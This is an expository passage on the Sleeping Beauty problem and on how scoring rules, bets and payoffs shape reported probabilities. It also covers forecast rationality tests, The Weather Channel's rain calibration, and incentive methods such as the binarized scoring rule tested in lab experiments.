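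Kierland and Monton do take a side when the wakings belong to different people. In their duplication case, God makes a copy of Beauty on a copy of the Earth if the coin lands tails, and nobody forgets anything. Adding the two women's inaccuracies gives a credence in heads of 1/3. But they hold that Beauty shouldn't make her own beliefs less accurate for the sake of someone else's, so she should average the inaccuracies instead, which gives 1/2. They also dislike what the reasoning for 1/3 implies. If God makes 999 copies, it gives heads a credence of 1/1000. By the same reasoning, someone who gives a tiny credence to the idea that the world keeps splitting into billions of copies would have to become nearly certain of it as time passed.

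Kierland and Monton allow that Beauty could have other reasons to aim for 1/3. If she and her copy were each going to suffer pain in proportion to their inaccuracy, and she wanted to minimize the total pain in the world, she would plan on 1/3. They call this an ethical reason and see no problem with it conflicting with an epistemic one.

Simulation does not settle the duplication case. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey* simulates a similar case, in which a coin decides whether one or two Beauties come into existence. When a Beauty learns that she is in Room 1, the coin has landed heads about 67% of the time. But the program picks one of the two rooms at random whenever the coin lands tails, and a commenter objected that this assumes the halfer's way of counting.

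### The same report from an ordinary coin

Now take away the amnesia. An examiner asks a respondent who is wide awake for the probability that a fair coin will land heads. He warns her that he will count her score twice if it lands tails. Her expected score is

½(1 − r)² + ½ × 2r²

which is the same as Beauty's when the researchers add the scores, so her best report is also 1/3. But her credence is plainly 1/2, and she would say so if the examiner dropped the doubling. The respondent with a credence of 0.7 in rain would react in the same way. If her score counted double on a dry day, her best report would be 0.7/(0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or about 0.54.

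So the fact that adding the scores rewards a report of 1/3 doesn't by itself show that Beauty should believe 1/3. A thirder will reply that the two cases differ in an important way. The person with the ordinary coin forms one opinion, and the examiner multiplies its score. When Beauty's coin lands tails, she wakes twice and forms an opinion each time. The second waking is another occasion on which she can be right or wrong, and it is normal to score such occasions separately, just as a forecaster gets two scores for forecasts on two mornings.

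This is a good reason to add Beauty's scores, and it doesn't apply to the ordinary coin, but it doesn't show that the thirder's credence is correct. A halfer can agree that tails brings two occasions of belief and still give only probability 1/2 to the present occasion being one of them. To persuade her, a thirder has to go back to something like Elga's argument about the untossed coin.

### Whether her answers move together

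The calculations that gave 1/3 for added scores and 1/2 for averaged ones assumed that Beauty plans her answers on Sunday. Once she is awake, she has a waking credence and a single answer to give. If the coin landed tails, she also answers on the other day, and nothing she does now can change that answer. But she is in exactly the same state of mind on both days, so her answer now is very strong evidence of her answer on the other day.

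Decision theorists disagree about how much such evidence should matter. A causal decision theorist judges an act by what it would cause, while an evidential decision theorist judges it by what she could expect to be true if she did it. The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because people who do that usually get the million. A causal decision theorist takes both, because her choice can't change what is already in the closed box and the second box adds a thousand dollars.

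Suppose the researchers add the scores, and Beauty's waking credence in heads is p. If she reasons causally, she treats the score for her other answer as fixed and minimises

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

so she reports p. If she treats her answers as moving together, she counts the tails penalty twice and minimises

p(1 − r)² + 2(1 − p)r²

which is lowest at r = p/(2 − p).

| Beauty's credence in heads | Best report if she treats her other answer as fixed | Best report if she treats her answers as moving together |
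|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (halfer) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 (thirder) | 1/3 | 1/5 |

A report of 1/3 therefore fits either credence. The 1/5 comes from counting the second tails waking twice, once in the credence and once in the penalty. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey* calls someone who does this a "Fifther". In its simulation of a coin that lands tails two times in three, the coin has landed heads on about 20% of all wakings.

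Both routes to 1/3 lead to the report Beauty would have chosen on Sunday, which has the lowest expected score, 0.333. The expected score, also calculated from Sunday, is 0.375 for the causal halfer's report of 1/2 and 0.36 for the evidential thirder's report of 1/5.

If scores are averaged within each run, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer again both follow the best Sunday plan, which here is to report 1/2. The causal halfer now reports 2/3, because her current answer contributes only half its penalty if the coin landed tails, and the evidential thirder reports 1/3.

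Briggs drew the general conclusion in 2010 that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. Kierland and Monton had already noticed that the two answers to Sleeping Beauty come from two ways of calculating inaccuracy, much as the two answers to Newcomb's problem come from two competing decision theories. Briggs's result shows which beliefs and decision theories work well together, but it doesn't settle what credence Beauty should have if she is undecided between the decision theories. It is also odd that a view about Newcomb's problem should affect her credence that a coin landed heads. A halfer who reasons causally could conclude that this kind of scoring puts her at a disadvantage and keep her belief.

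### Bets on the coin

Christopher Hitchcock presented the best-known betting argument for 1/3 in 2004. It uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person finds acceptable individually but that together lose her money whatever happens. The bookmaker sleeps and wakes on the same schedule as Beauty, with the same memory loss, so he never knows anything she doesn't.

On Sunday, Beauty bets $15 on tails at even odds. Each time she wakes, the bookmaker offers her a $10 bet on heads, also at even odds. If she is a halfer, she considers this bet fair and accepts it. If the coin landed heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it landed tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. She loses $5 either way. A thirder would turn down the waking bets, because she thinks heads is only half as likely as tails.

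Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, deny that this shows anything about Beauty's credence. They argue that people should bet at odds that match their credences only under certain conditions, one of which earlier writers had overlooked, and that Beauty's credences should not match her fair betting odds. Each time she wakes, a halfer can reason that if the coin landed tails, she makes the same bet on both days, so she is risking $20 to win $10. She can refuse the bet while still believing 1/2, just as the person with the ordinary coin reports 1/3 while believing 1/2.

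This way out depends on her assuming that she will decide the same way at both wakings. A causal halfer considers only the bet in front of her, treats the other as settled, and accepts. An evidential thirder has the opposite problem. Suppose that on Sunday she bets $15 on heads, and at each waking she can take a bet that wins $5 on tails and loses $20 on heads. She counts the tails win as $10, since she would accept at both wakings, and thinks tails twice as likely as heads, so the bet seems fair to her. If she takes it, she also loses $5 overall, however the coin lands.

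Evidential reasoning may not protect halfers in every version of the problem. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a variant in which evidential decision theorists lose money whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument also assumes that a person's choice is evidence of what she would do in situations where her information is different but symmetric, as well as in those where it is exactly the same.

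Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing but have serious doubts of their own about Hitchcock's argument. They offer a new Dutch book that they think avoids those doubts. The bookmaker waits until Beauty has learned that it is Monday, so she makes only one more bet however the coin lands. Lewis's Beauty is then 2/3 confident in heads and will risk $20 to win $10 on it. Combined with Sunday's $15 bet on tails, this loses her $5 either way, and the loss can't be explained by a doubled bet.

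That is a stronger objection to Lewis than Hitchcock's, but it doesn't force anyone to believe 1/3 on waking. A double halfer's credence in heads is still 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, so she refuses the second bet and avoids a guaranteed loss. Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (2008) argues that even a halfer who accepts a Dutch book need not be irrational. Causal decision theorists already take a similar view of Newcomb's problem, where they usually get only a thousand dollars but don't think they reasoned badly.

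### Whether the question needs a payoff

Some people think the original question is incomplete. By 2010, contributors to the discussion forum LessWrong were arguing that Beauty should ask what the number is for. If the researchers add up her scores from every awakening, she should report 1/3, and if they count each run once, she should report 1/2. If nobody will use the answer, it doesn't matter what she says. On this view, halfers and thirders agree on everything that happens and disagree about a word, like people arguing about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it.

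Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, first published in 2011, is a systematic version of this approach. It determines what linked decision-makers should do without assigning probabilities to being at a particular waking or being a particular copy. Suppose that at every waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total gain, she should pay up to 2/3 of a dollar, because on tails she gains twice. If she wants the largest average gain per waking within a run, she should pay up to half a dollar. The most she should pay depends on what she wants and on how her decisions are linked, and the only probability used in either calculation is the coin's probability of 1/2.

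This account of what Beauty should report is convincing, because once the payoffs are fixed, the best plan she can make on Sunday follows from a probability that nobody disputes. It is less convincing as an account of what she should believe, because Elga and Lewis disagree about more than terminology. Once Beauty knows that it is Monday and the coin is still to be tossed, Elga gives heads a probability of 1/2 and Lewis gives it 2/3. They would then recommend different answers even though she answers only once and the payoffs are ordinary.

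Someone who thinks credence is independent of betting can say that Beauty has a definite degree of belief on waking, and that a payoff which doubles on tails measures it poorly. That fits the working definition of a held credence but leaves open which credence is right. The best arguments on that question are still Elga's about the untossed coin and Lewis's about the lack of new evidence. Accuracy arguments add little, because the choice between adding and averaging scores across awakenings raises the same disagreement. Betting arguments count more strongly against Lewis's 2/3 than against the 1/2 on waking. Someone who defines credence by betting behaviour can't separate credence from betting so easily, and has to say which bets count.

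A researcher who only wants to find out what Beauty believes should add the scores if he knows that she reasons causally, and average them within each run if he knows that she treats her answer at one waking as evidence of her answer at the other. When the scoring matches her reasoning in this way, a halfer reports 1/2 and a thirder reports 1/3. If he doesn't know how she reasons, changing the payoffs won't help him tell a causal thirder from an evidential halfer. The thirder gives all three possible wakings equal credence. The halfer gives heads and tails equal credence, but counts the payoffs at both tails wakings. As long as the payoffs add up over the wakings, both weigh them in the same proportions and give the same reports. Telling Beauty that it is Monday before asking her would identify a follower of Lewis, whose best report is then 2/3, but a thirder and a double halfer would both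 report 1/2.

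## Giving and reading probabilities when the rule is not stated

People often ask for a probability without saying how they will judge it. The respondent then faces an *unstated rule*, a scoring rule that she doesn't learn before she answers. Scores are penalties again in this section, so lower is better. If she can estimate how likely the examiner is to use each of several rules, she can weight her expected score under each rule by that likelihood and look for the report with the lowest average, as before.

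### Reporting under an unknown rule

Suppose the respondent with a credence of 0.7 in rain thinks the examiner is equally likely to use the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Her expected penalty is the average of her expected penalties under the two rules. A report of 0.7 has the lowest expected penalty under each rule, so it also has the lowest average. The same reasoning covers any number of strictly proper rules in any proportions, so a respondent who is sure that the rule is strictly proper doesn't need to know which one it is. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, proves the counterpart for forecasts of quantities, which is that if the same forecast has the lowest expected error under several measures, it also has the lowest under any mixture of them.

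The mixture can even include rules that are proper but not strictly proper. Under accuracy scoring alone, all reports above 0.5 are equally good for her, but if there is any chance that the examiner will use the Brier score instead, 0.7 is her single best report.

All this assumes that the choice of rule does not depend on the weather. If the examiner uses the Brier score on wet days and the logarithmic score on dry ones, the combination is not proper, although each rule is. The respondent would minimise 0.7(1 − r)² − 0.3 ln(1 − r), and her best report would be about 0.54 rather than 0.7, because the logarithmic rule penalises a high report on a dry day more heavily.

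A chance of an improper rule also changes the answer. Let w be the probability that the examiner uses the Brier score, and 1 − w the probability that he uses the linear rule, which rewards anyone above 0.5 for reporting 1. Then

expected penalty = w[p(1 − p) + (r − p)²] + (1 − w)[p − (2p − 1)r]

Setting the slope to zero gives the best report:

r = p + (2p − 1)(1 − w)/(2w)

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula goes past them. At a credence of 0.7, the best report is 0.75 when w is 0.8, 0.9 when w is 0.5, and 1 when w is 0.4 or less. With even chances, moving from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.04 to her expected penalty if the rule turns out to be the Brier score and saves her 0.08 if it turns out to be the linear one. If she is unsure about w itself, she can put her average estimate into the formula, because the expected penalty depends on w in a straight line.

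The result depends on which proper rule is in the mixture. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the respondent's best report is only 0.77 when w is 0.5, 0.80 when w is 0.4, and 0.93 when w is 0.1. She should never report 1 unless she is certain of rain, because even a small chance of an infinite penalty outweighs anything she could gain under the linear rule.

### Working back to the credence

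Someone who receives the report has to run the calculation backwards. For reports strictly between 0 and 1 under the Brier and linear mixture, the credence is

p = w × r + (1 − w) × ½

which is a weighted average of the report and one half. A report of 0.9 means a credence of 0.9 if w is 1, 0.82 if w is 0.8, 0.7 if w is 0.5, and 0.6 if w is 0.25. If the reader knows nothing about w, 0.9 could come from any credence above 0.5 and up to 0.9. A report of 1 leaves a range even when he does know w. At w = 0.5 it fits every credence from 0.75 upwards.

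The w in this formula is the respondent's guess about which rule the examiner will use. An examiner who always meant to use the Brier score will still get a report of 0.9 from a respondent whose probability is 0.7 and who thinks the linear rule just as likely. To interpret that report, the examiner has to know how likely the respondent thought each rule was, much as a reader of Beauty's 0.4 had to know that she was unsure how the researchers would count her wakings.

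A long record doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose one respondent has well-calibrated credences and always puts even chances on the two rules. About 70% of the claims she reports at 0.9 will turn out true. A second respondent knows that the rule is the Brier score and reports her credences honestly, but she is overconfident, and only 70% of the claims she reports at 0.9 are true. Their records can match at every report. To tell them apart, the examiner can announce the Brier score and ask again. If both understand and believe him, only the first will lower her 0.9 to 0.7.

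### A stake in the outcome

Announcing a strictly proper rule is not enough if the respondent cares which way the event goes. Take a binarized scoring rule that gives her a fixed prize with probability 1 − (r − y)². Let the prize be worth v₁ to her if the event happens and v₀ if it doesn't. She chooses r to maximise

pv₁(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)v₀(1 − r²)

and the solution satisfies

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × v₁/v₀

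In *Identification of misreported beliefs*, Tsakas (2021) shows that under every strictly proper binarized rule, the odds a forecaster reports equal the odds she believes multiplied by the ratio of the prize's value to her when the event happens to its value when it doesn't. A prize worth half as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one therefore distorts her report exactly as a score that counts double on a dry day does.

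Elections are Tsakas's main example. American Democrats and Republicans usually give very different probabilities for politically charged events. Their beliefs may differ, but a gap can also arise because people enjoy a prize more when their own side wins. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both have a credence of 0.6 that the Democratic candidate will win, and each would enjoy the prize one and a half times as much after a victory for their own side. The Democrat reports 0.69 and the Republican reports 0.5, so a survey would find a gap of 19 points even though their beliefs are identical.

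Offering more bets won't close this gap in the reader's knowledge. As Tsakas explains, theorists have long known that for any credence, some values of v₁ and v₀ produce exactly the same choices among bets. Economists who elicit beliefs usually assume that the two values are equal, which is reasonable for a stranger's coin toss but a poor assumption for a respondent's own exam results.

Tsakas tries to find out whether the report is higher or lower than the credence, rather than recover the credence itself. His method requires that the experimenter can do something to make the event more likely, such as donate to the Democratic campaign. After reporting, the respondent chooses between two coin tosses. In the risky one, she gets the prize and the campaign gets the donation if the coin lands heads, and neither gets anything if it lands tails. In the hedged one, she gets the prize on heads and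 the campaign gets the donation on tails.

The donation has an even chance of happening either way, so her choice can't affect the election. It only determines whether she wins the prize in the case where a Democratic victory is slightly more likely or in the case where it is slightly less likely. She prefers the risky toss exactly when the prize is worth more to her after a Democratic victory than after a defeat, which by the equation above is exactly when her report is higher than her credence. If she prefers the hedged toss, her report is too low, and if she is indifferent, it equals her credence.

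The experimenter doesn't have to know how much the donation helps, only that it does. But the respondent must not care about the donation for any other reason. In another of Tsakas's examples, a young economist reports the chance that a top journal will take her paper, and the action is a good word with a friendly editor. If she has moral objections to lobbying, the experimenter can no longer learn what he wants to know from her choice. He should also pick one of the two tasks at random, pay only for that one, and donate only if it is the second, so that the prospect of a donation doesn't affect the original report.

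### Beliefs without a single number

So far the respondent has had a definite credence, whatever she reported. Some forecasters would say that the evidence supports only a range, for example that the probability of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, ask whether any scoring rule could reward such a person for reporting exactly that range. They call a rule proper if the honest report has at least as good an expected score as any other report under every probability in the range, and strictly proper if it also has a better one under at least one of them.

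No strictly proper rule of this kind exists. Under such a rule, a forecaster whose credence is exactly 0.7 would have to expect a better score from "0.7" than from "0.6 to 0.8". A forecaster whose belief is the range 0.6 to 0.8 would have to expect "0.6 to 0.8" to score at least as well as "0.7" under every probability in the range, including 0.7. These two conditions contradict each other at 0.7. Singh and colleagues add that a rule that is merely proper has to give every report the same score, which makes it useless. Several earlier papers, going back to 2012, reached similar conclusions.

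Singh and colleagues avoid the result by including the person who will use the forecast. She has to turn the range into a decision, perhaps by averaging over it or assuming the worst, and she can pay the forecaster a share of what the decision earns. But announcing her method isn't enough, because if the forecaster knows she will use the midpoint, then "0.6 to 0.8", "0.5 to 0.9" and "0.7" all lead to the same decision and payment.

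So the user announces only how likely she is to use each method in a family, and draws one after she has the report. For example, she could promise to average the two ends of the reported range, with a random weight between 0 and 1 on the upper end and the rest on the lower end, and to apply the Brier score to the result. A forecaster who believes 0.6 to 0.8 then does best by reporting both ends honestly, since any other pair would produce the wrong probability for almost every weight. Reporting 0.7 alone would add about 0.003 to the forecaster's expected penalty.

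Randomising over scoring methods, which was harmless for a single credence, makes elicitation possible here. It works only if the forecaster weighs her prospects the way the user does. When the user's draw puts 0.3 on the upper end of the range, the forecaster must give that end the same 0.3 weight in judging her expected score. A forecaster who always judged her prospects by the worst case could prefer a different report.

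### "Best guess" without a target

Ambiguity is worse when someone asks for a single-number estimate of a quantity, such as how long a job will take. Suppose a builder thinks a job will take 1 month with probability 0.4, 2 months with probability 0.3, and 10 months with probability 0.3. The table lists her expected penalty for four possible answers under five ways of measuring error.

| Error measure | "1 month" | "2 months" | "4 months" | "10 months" | Best answer |
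|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any miss, 0 for an exact hit | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Distance | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Squared distance | 24.6 | 19.6 | 15.6 | 51.6 | 4 |
| Distance divided by the outcome | 0.42 | 0.64 | 1.68 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Distance divided by the forecast | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10 |

Her most likely duration is 1 month, her median is 2 and her mean is 4, although she gives the job no chance of taking 4 months. All of these are sensible answers to "What's your best guess?" A client who hears "one month" and budgets as if it were the average will run out of money. If he hears "four months", he may think she expects the job to take about that long.

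In Gneiting's simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price, a statistician loses on some error measures to forecasters who know less, because nobody told her which measure would count. She knows how the simulation works and always forecasts the true mean. An optimist says 5 every day, and a pessimist says 0.05. The statistician wins on squared error, but the pessimist narrowly beats her on absolute error (0.96 to 0.97) and wins easily on percentage error. The optimist wins when the error is divided by the forecast. A fourth forecaster, who has the statistician's knowledge but adapts her answer to each measure, has or ties for the best score every time.

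Percentage error is the measure to worry about in practice. In three surveys of businesses that Gneiting summarises, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. The measure divides the error by the outcome. A positive forecast that is too low can therefore be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by several hundred per cent, so a sales team that knows this will forecast low.

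Gneiting recommends one of two steps before anyone forecasts. The person asking can disclose the error measure and let the forecaster work out the best answer, or he can name the quantity he wants, such as the mean or the 90% quantile (the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding), and use a measure that rewards it. The second option isn't always available. Gneiting proves that no error measure rewards honest reports of conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases, which banks use widely. He left open whether one exists for the most likely value, but according to *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017), a later proof showed that in general none does. The first row of the table works because the builder's job can take only three different lengths of time.

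Professional forecasters usually get neither kind of guidance. Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams, quoted by Gneiting, complained in 2009 that users of economic forecasts tend to treat them as means. The forecasters were only asked to "predict" or to give their best prediction, and nobody had defined "best". Some may report means, others medians or most likely values, and those who consider errors in one direction worse than errors in the other may report something higher or lower than all three.

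### Inferring the target from past forecasts

If nobody named the target, an analyst can try to infer it from enough past forecasts and outcomes. Suppose the builder loses four times as much for each month a job runs over her forecast as for each month it finishes early. Her best forecast is then her 80% quantile, which is 10 months for the job in the table. Over many jobs of different kinds, about 80% will finish within her forecast. The analyst can divide that 80% by the remaining 20% and conclude that a month over costs her four times as much as a month early.

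He has to assume that the builder judges accurately how long jobs take. Another builder might lose equally from both kinds of error and report her honest median, but be so pessimistic that 80% of jobs finish within the time she reports. He can test only part of this assumption. If the first builder uses her information well, 80% of her jobs should finish within the reported time whatever she knew beforehand, in winter and in summer, and after good years and bad. If the share is 95% in winter and 65% in summer, a fixed cost ratio can't explain her forecasts.

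Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, turn this reasoning into a statistical method. Earlier economists had assumed a penalty, usually squared error, and tested whether forecasters were rational given that penalty. The new method is used to find which member of a family of penalties, if any, would make the forecasts rational. The analyst doesn't need to know how the forecasters reached their numbers. When the method was applied to IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in the G7 countries, allowing different penalties for forecasting too high and too low could substantially change the conclusion about whether the forecasts were rational.

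*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a companion paper by Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), applies it to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected quarterly predictions for the American economy since 1968 without specifying what the forecasts should aim at. The paper covers output growth forecasts by the 108 people who took part in at least 20 quarters. For 90 of them, growth was higher on average than they had predicted. If the forecasters wanted to minimise squared error, a standard test rejects rationality for 29 of them at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about five rejections. If the penalty for predicting too much growth can differ from the penalty for predicting too little, the rejection rate drops to about 5%. On this account, most of the forecasters behaved as if predicting too much growth was somewhat worse.

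Unequal costs are therefore a plausible explanation, but the evidence is modest. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that with as few as 20 forecasts per person, the test would miss a good deal of irrationality. They also prove that the standard test can't tell irrational forecasts from lopsided costs, and that the two can cancel out, letting a forecaster who wastes information pass. Their approach separates the two only by assuming that each forecaster's costs have a particular shape and stay the same over time. A 1991 study they cite gives an independent reason to doubt squared error. In it, commercial forecasts of interest rates had large squared errors but were good at predicting whether rates would rise or fall, which was closer to what made money.

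Patton and Timmermann (2007) let the penalty for forecast errors vary with the state of the economy. They also derive tests for forecasters whose penalty is entirely unknown, but these need stronger assumptions about how the economy itself behaves. For the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts of growth, they fit the penalty with a flexible curve made of quadratic pieces whose shape depends on how fast the economy actually grew. This flexibility requires a lot of data. By their own account, the version with a varying penalty seems to need at least a thousand observations, or 250 years of quarterly data, before its error rates are close to the stated ones.

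Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2015) argue in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* that searching for the penalty is futile, because many penalties reward the same forecast. Squared error, for example, is one of infinitely many penalties that reward reporting the mean. For the same reason, no one can tell from honest probabilities whether the forecaster was facing the Brier score or the logarithmic score. The analyst can hope to find only the target, meaning the feature of her beliefs that the forecaster reports, and even that isn't always possible. In one of their simulations, the same series of forecasts is both a 40% quantile and a kind of lopsided mean, and no amount of data could show which the forecaster had in mind.

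They apply their method to 176 quarters of Federal Reserve forecasts, from 1969 to 2012. Forecasts from the end of the preceding quarter are consistent with always reporting the 59% quantile, which is slightly optimistic. Those from the middle of that quarter fit a quantile that rises with the forecast, but don't fit any constant quantile well. The fitted formula makes a forecast of no growth roughly the 46% quantile and a forecast of 4% growth the 63% quantile. The optimism when growth looked strong is fairly clear in the data, but the pessimism when it looked weak could be chance.

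The second data set is 2,192 daily forecasts of rainfall in London from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Schmidt and colleagues use lopsided means here instead of quantiles because so many days are dry. A forecast of 10 millimetres fits a target that weighs underestimating the rain more than twice as heavily as overestimating it. At 1 millimetre, the target that fits gives slightly more weight to overestimating.

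Forecasts from an economic institution and a weather model both seem to be overstated when they predict something extreme. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that forecasters have an incentive to avoid missing extreme events, because the public mostly judges them on those. They also mention the psychological finding that people tend to be overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones, which would make the overstatement a mistake rather than a strategy. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that the forecasts are the best possible for some target.

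The test of that assumption also depends on which information the analyst includes. In one set of simulations with 250 forecasts, the test rejected a wrong model of the target in 97% of runs when the information included the forecast itself. When it included only past outcomes, the test rejected the wrong model in 10% of runs, no more often than it would have rejected a correct one. Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments*, offer a way to select useful and valid conditions from a large number of candidates. Their method helps the analyst choose what to include but still relies on the assumption.

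### Inflated forecasts of rain

Probabilities for yes-or-no events pose the same problem. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compares 169,163 forecasts from the website of The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, with hourly records from nearby weather stations. Bickel and Kim collected the forecasts over 14 months in 2004–2006, for 42 places and up to nine days ahead.

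The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but its low ones greatly overstated the chance of rain. It gave a 20% chance 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions. Across all same-day forecasts, the average probability was 23%, and it rained 18% of the time.

A rough check suggests that one plausible incentive for this doesn't fit the figures well. Viewers who get soaked after a forecast of 5% will complain, and viewers who carry an umbrella for nothing probably won't, so forecasters might give more weight to errors on wet days, as the respondent with a stake in the outcome did. If they knew that the chance was 5.5%, they would have to weigh wet days about 4.3 times as heavily as dry ones to report 20%. The same weighting would turn a credence of 13% into a report of 40%, so rain would have followed only about 13% of the 40% forecasts,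 but those forecasts were accurate. If the forecasters had instead thought they might be scored linearly, the fit would be even worse, because that would have pushed their low reports towards zero.

An incentive could still have influenced the forecasts if it applied only to small probabilities, since viewers may feel that 40% was fair warning. Alternatively, the forecasters may have believed that rain was likelier than it was on days that looked mostly dry. The data on forecasts and outcomes fit either explanation.

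Bickel and Kim point to the software instead. The Weather Channel's meteorologists didn't type in probabilities. They edited a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and an algorithm calculated the change in probability. A forecaster who wanted to mention a slight risk of a storm could therefore raise the probability without believing the new number or having any reason to exaggerate. Company rules also affected the longer-range forecasts. Of 16,815 forecasts made eight days ahead, 4,082 gave a 60% chance of rain and only 95 gave 50%. In a follow-up paper, *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim also attribute the earlier results to the company's policies and tools, including its avoidance of 50%.

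The meteorologists seldom changed forecasts for more than six days ahead, and those forecasts were worse overall, so the meteorologists were adding skill as well as bias. Bickel and Kim say only that the bias could be a by-product of the tools. They learned about the tools from a meteorologist and software designer at the company, who explained how it made its forecasts.

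## Eliciting probabilities from people: the choice of rule and how much to explain

The Weather Channel's meteorologists had no stated rule to respond to. An experimenter who wants to know people's credences can announce a rule and pay them according to it, but must choose the rule and decide how much of it to explain. In some experiments, explaining a good rule in detail made the answers worse.

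### Four ways to pay for a probability

Suppose the experimenter can spend up to $8 to find out how likely the respondent thinks rain is, and the respondent's credence is again 0.7. Payments in this section are rewards, so higher is better.

He could pay her $8 whatever she reports. A flat payment takes almost no time to explain and gives her no reason to misreport, but it also gives her no reason to think about the question, so he has to rely on her to take it seriously.

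He could use the Brier payment, $8 × [1 − (r − y)²], but risk aversion would then pull her report towards 0.5. He would also have to explain squared error to people who may not have seen it since school.

A binarized scoring rule deals with risk aversion by fixing the prize at $8 and letting the report change only her chance of winning it. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of course slides, traces the idea back through Savage's 1971 paper to the 1950s. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui gave the rule its present name in 2013. One version of it works like this:

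1. The respondent reports r.
2. A computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1.
3. If it rains, she wins if r is above the smaller number. If it stays dry, she wins if r is below the larger one.

On a wet day she loses only if both numbers are above r, which has probability (1 − r)². On a dry day she loses only if both are below r, which has probability r². Her chances of winning are therefore 1 − (1 − r)² on a wet day and 1 − r² on a dry day. These are the same figures as in the Brier payment, but this rule can be explained without mentioning squares.

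If she reports 0.7, she wins with probability 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it doesn't. By her own credence, her overall chance is

0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79

Reporting 0.6 gives her an overall chance of 0.78 of winning the $8 prize, and reporting 0.5 gives her 0.75. An honest report would give her the best chance, but these misreports cost her only 8 cents and 32 cents on average.

In the fourth method, matching probabilities, the respondent compares a bet on rain with a lottery. Healy defines a credence of 0.7 as being indifferent between getting $8 if it rains and having a 70% chance of $8. The experimenter draws up a list of 100 rows, each offering a choice between $8 if it rains and a lottery for $8. The chance of winning the lottery is 1% on the first row, 2% on the second, and so on. The respondent says at which row she would switch to the lottery, and the experimenter picks a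 row at random and gives her the option she chose on that row. If she says 60 when she believes 70, and row 65 is picked, she gets a 65% chance of the prize instead of a bet she thinks has a 70% chance. Economists call this the BDM method, after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who proposed a similar one for finding out what people would pay for something.

With finely spaced rows, her overall chance of winning is

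½ + p²/2 − (r − p)²/2

which is 0.745 if she is honest, 0.74 if she reports 0.6 and 0.725 if she reports 0.5. Misreporting costs half as much as under the binarized rule. In exchange, the method asks less of her reasoning. Under the binarized rule she has to combine her own credence with two stated chances, as in the sum above. With the list she only has to choose the option she prefers on each row. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, show that if every rescaled version of the binarized Brier rule rewards a person's honesty, the list does too, but not the other way round.

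| Payment | What honest reporting relies on | Cost of reporting 0.5 at a credence of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Willingness to answer carefully | Nothing |
| Brier | Valuing money in proportion to its amount | 4% of the maximum payment |
| Binarized | Working out an overall chance of winning | 4 percentage points |
| Matching probabilities | Choosing the preferred option on each row | 2 percentage points |

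The last three methods also assume that money is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one.

### What people did when they saw the payoffs

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the binarized rule with a question whose answer was shown on the screen. In each of ten rounds, they picked a red or a blue urn at random and told participants, who were students in Pittsburgh, the chance of red, which was 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in ten. They then asked for the probability that the urn was red. Anyone who understood the question and wanted the best chance of the $8 prize should have repeated the stated chance.

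In the main version, participants had full information. The instructions told them that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, and described the two random numbers. As they moved a slider, the screen showed their chance of winning for each urn, and after each round they saw the chance they had earned. Even so, 41.5% of reports differed from the stated chance, by an average of 17 percentage points, and 85% of participants misreported at least once.

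When the stated chance was not 50%, most reports were false. About 54% of these false reports lay between the stated chance and 50%, a pattern Danz and colleagues call a pull to the centre, and 33% were too extreme. With a stated chance of 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% of the time if it is blue. A report of 70% wins 91% and 51% of the time. The 70% report is worse on average because red is four times as likely as blue, so the participant gives up 4 points to gain 3. It can still look attractive because the 15-point gain if the urn is blue is larger than the 5-point loss if it is red. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize either way. Risk aversion, measured separately, did not predict who misreported.

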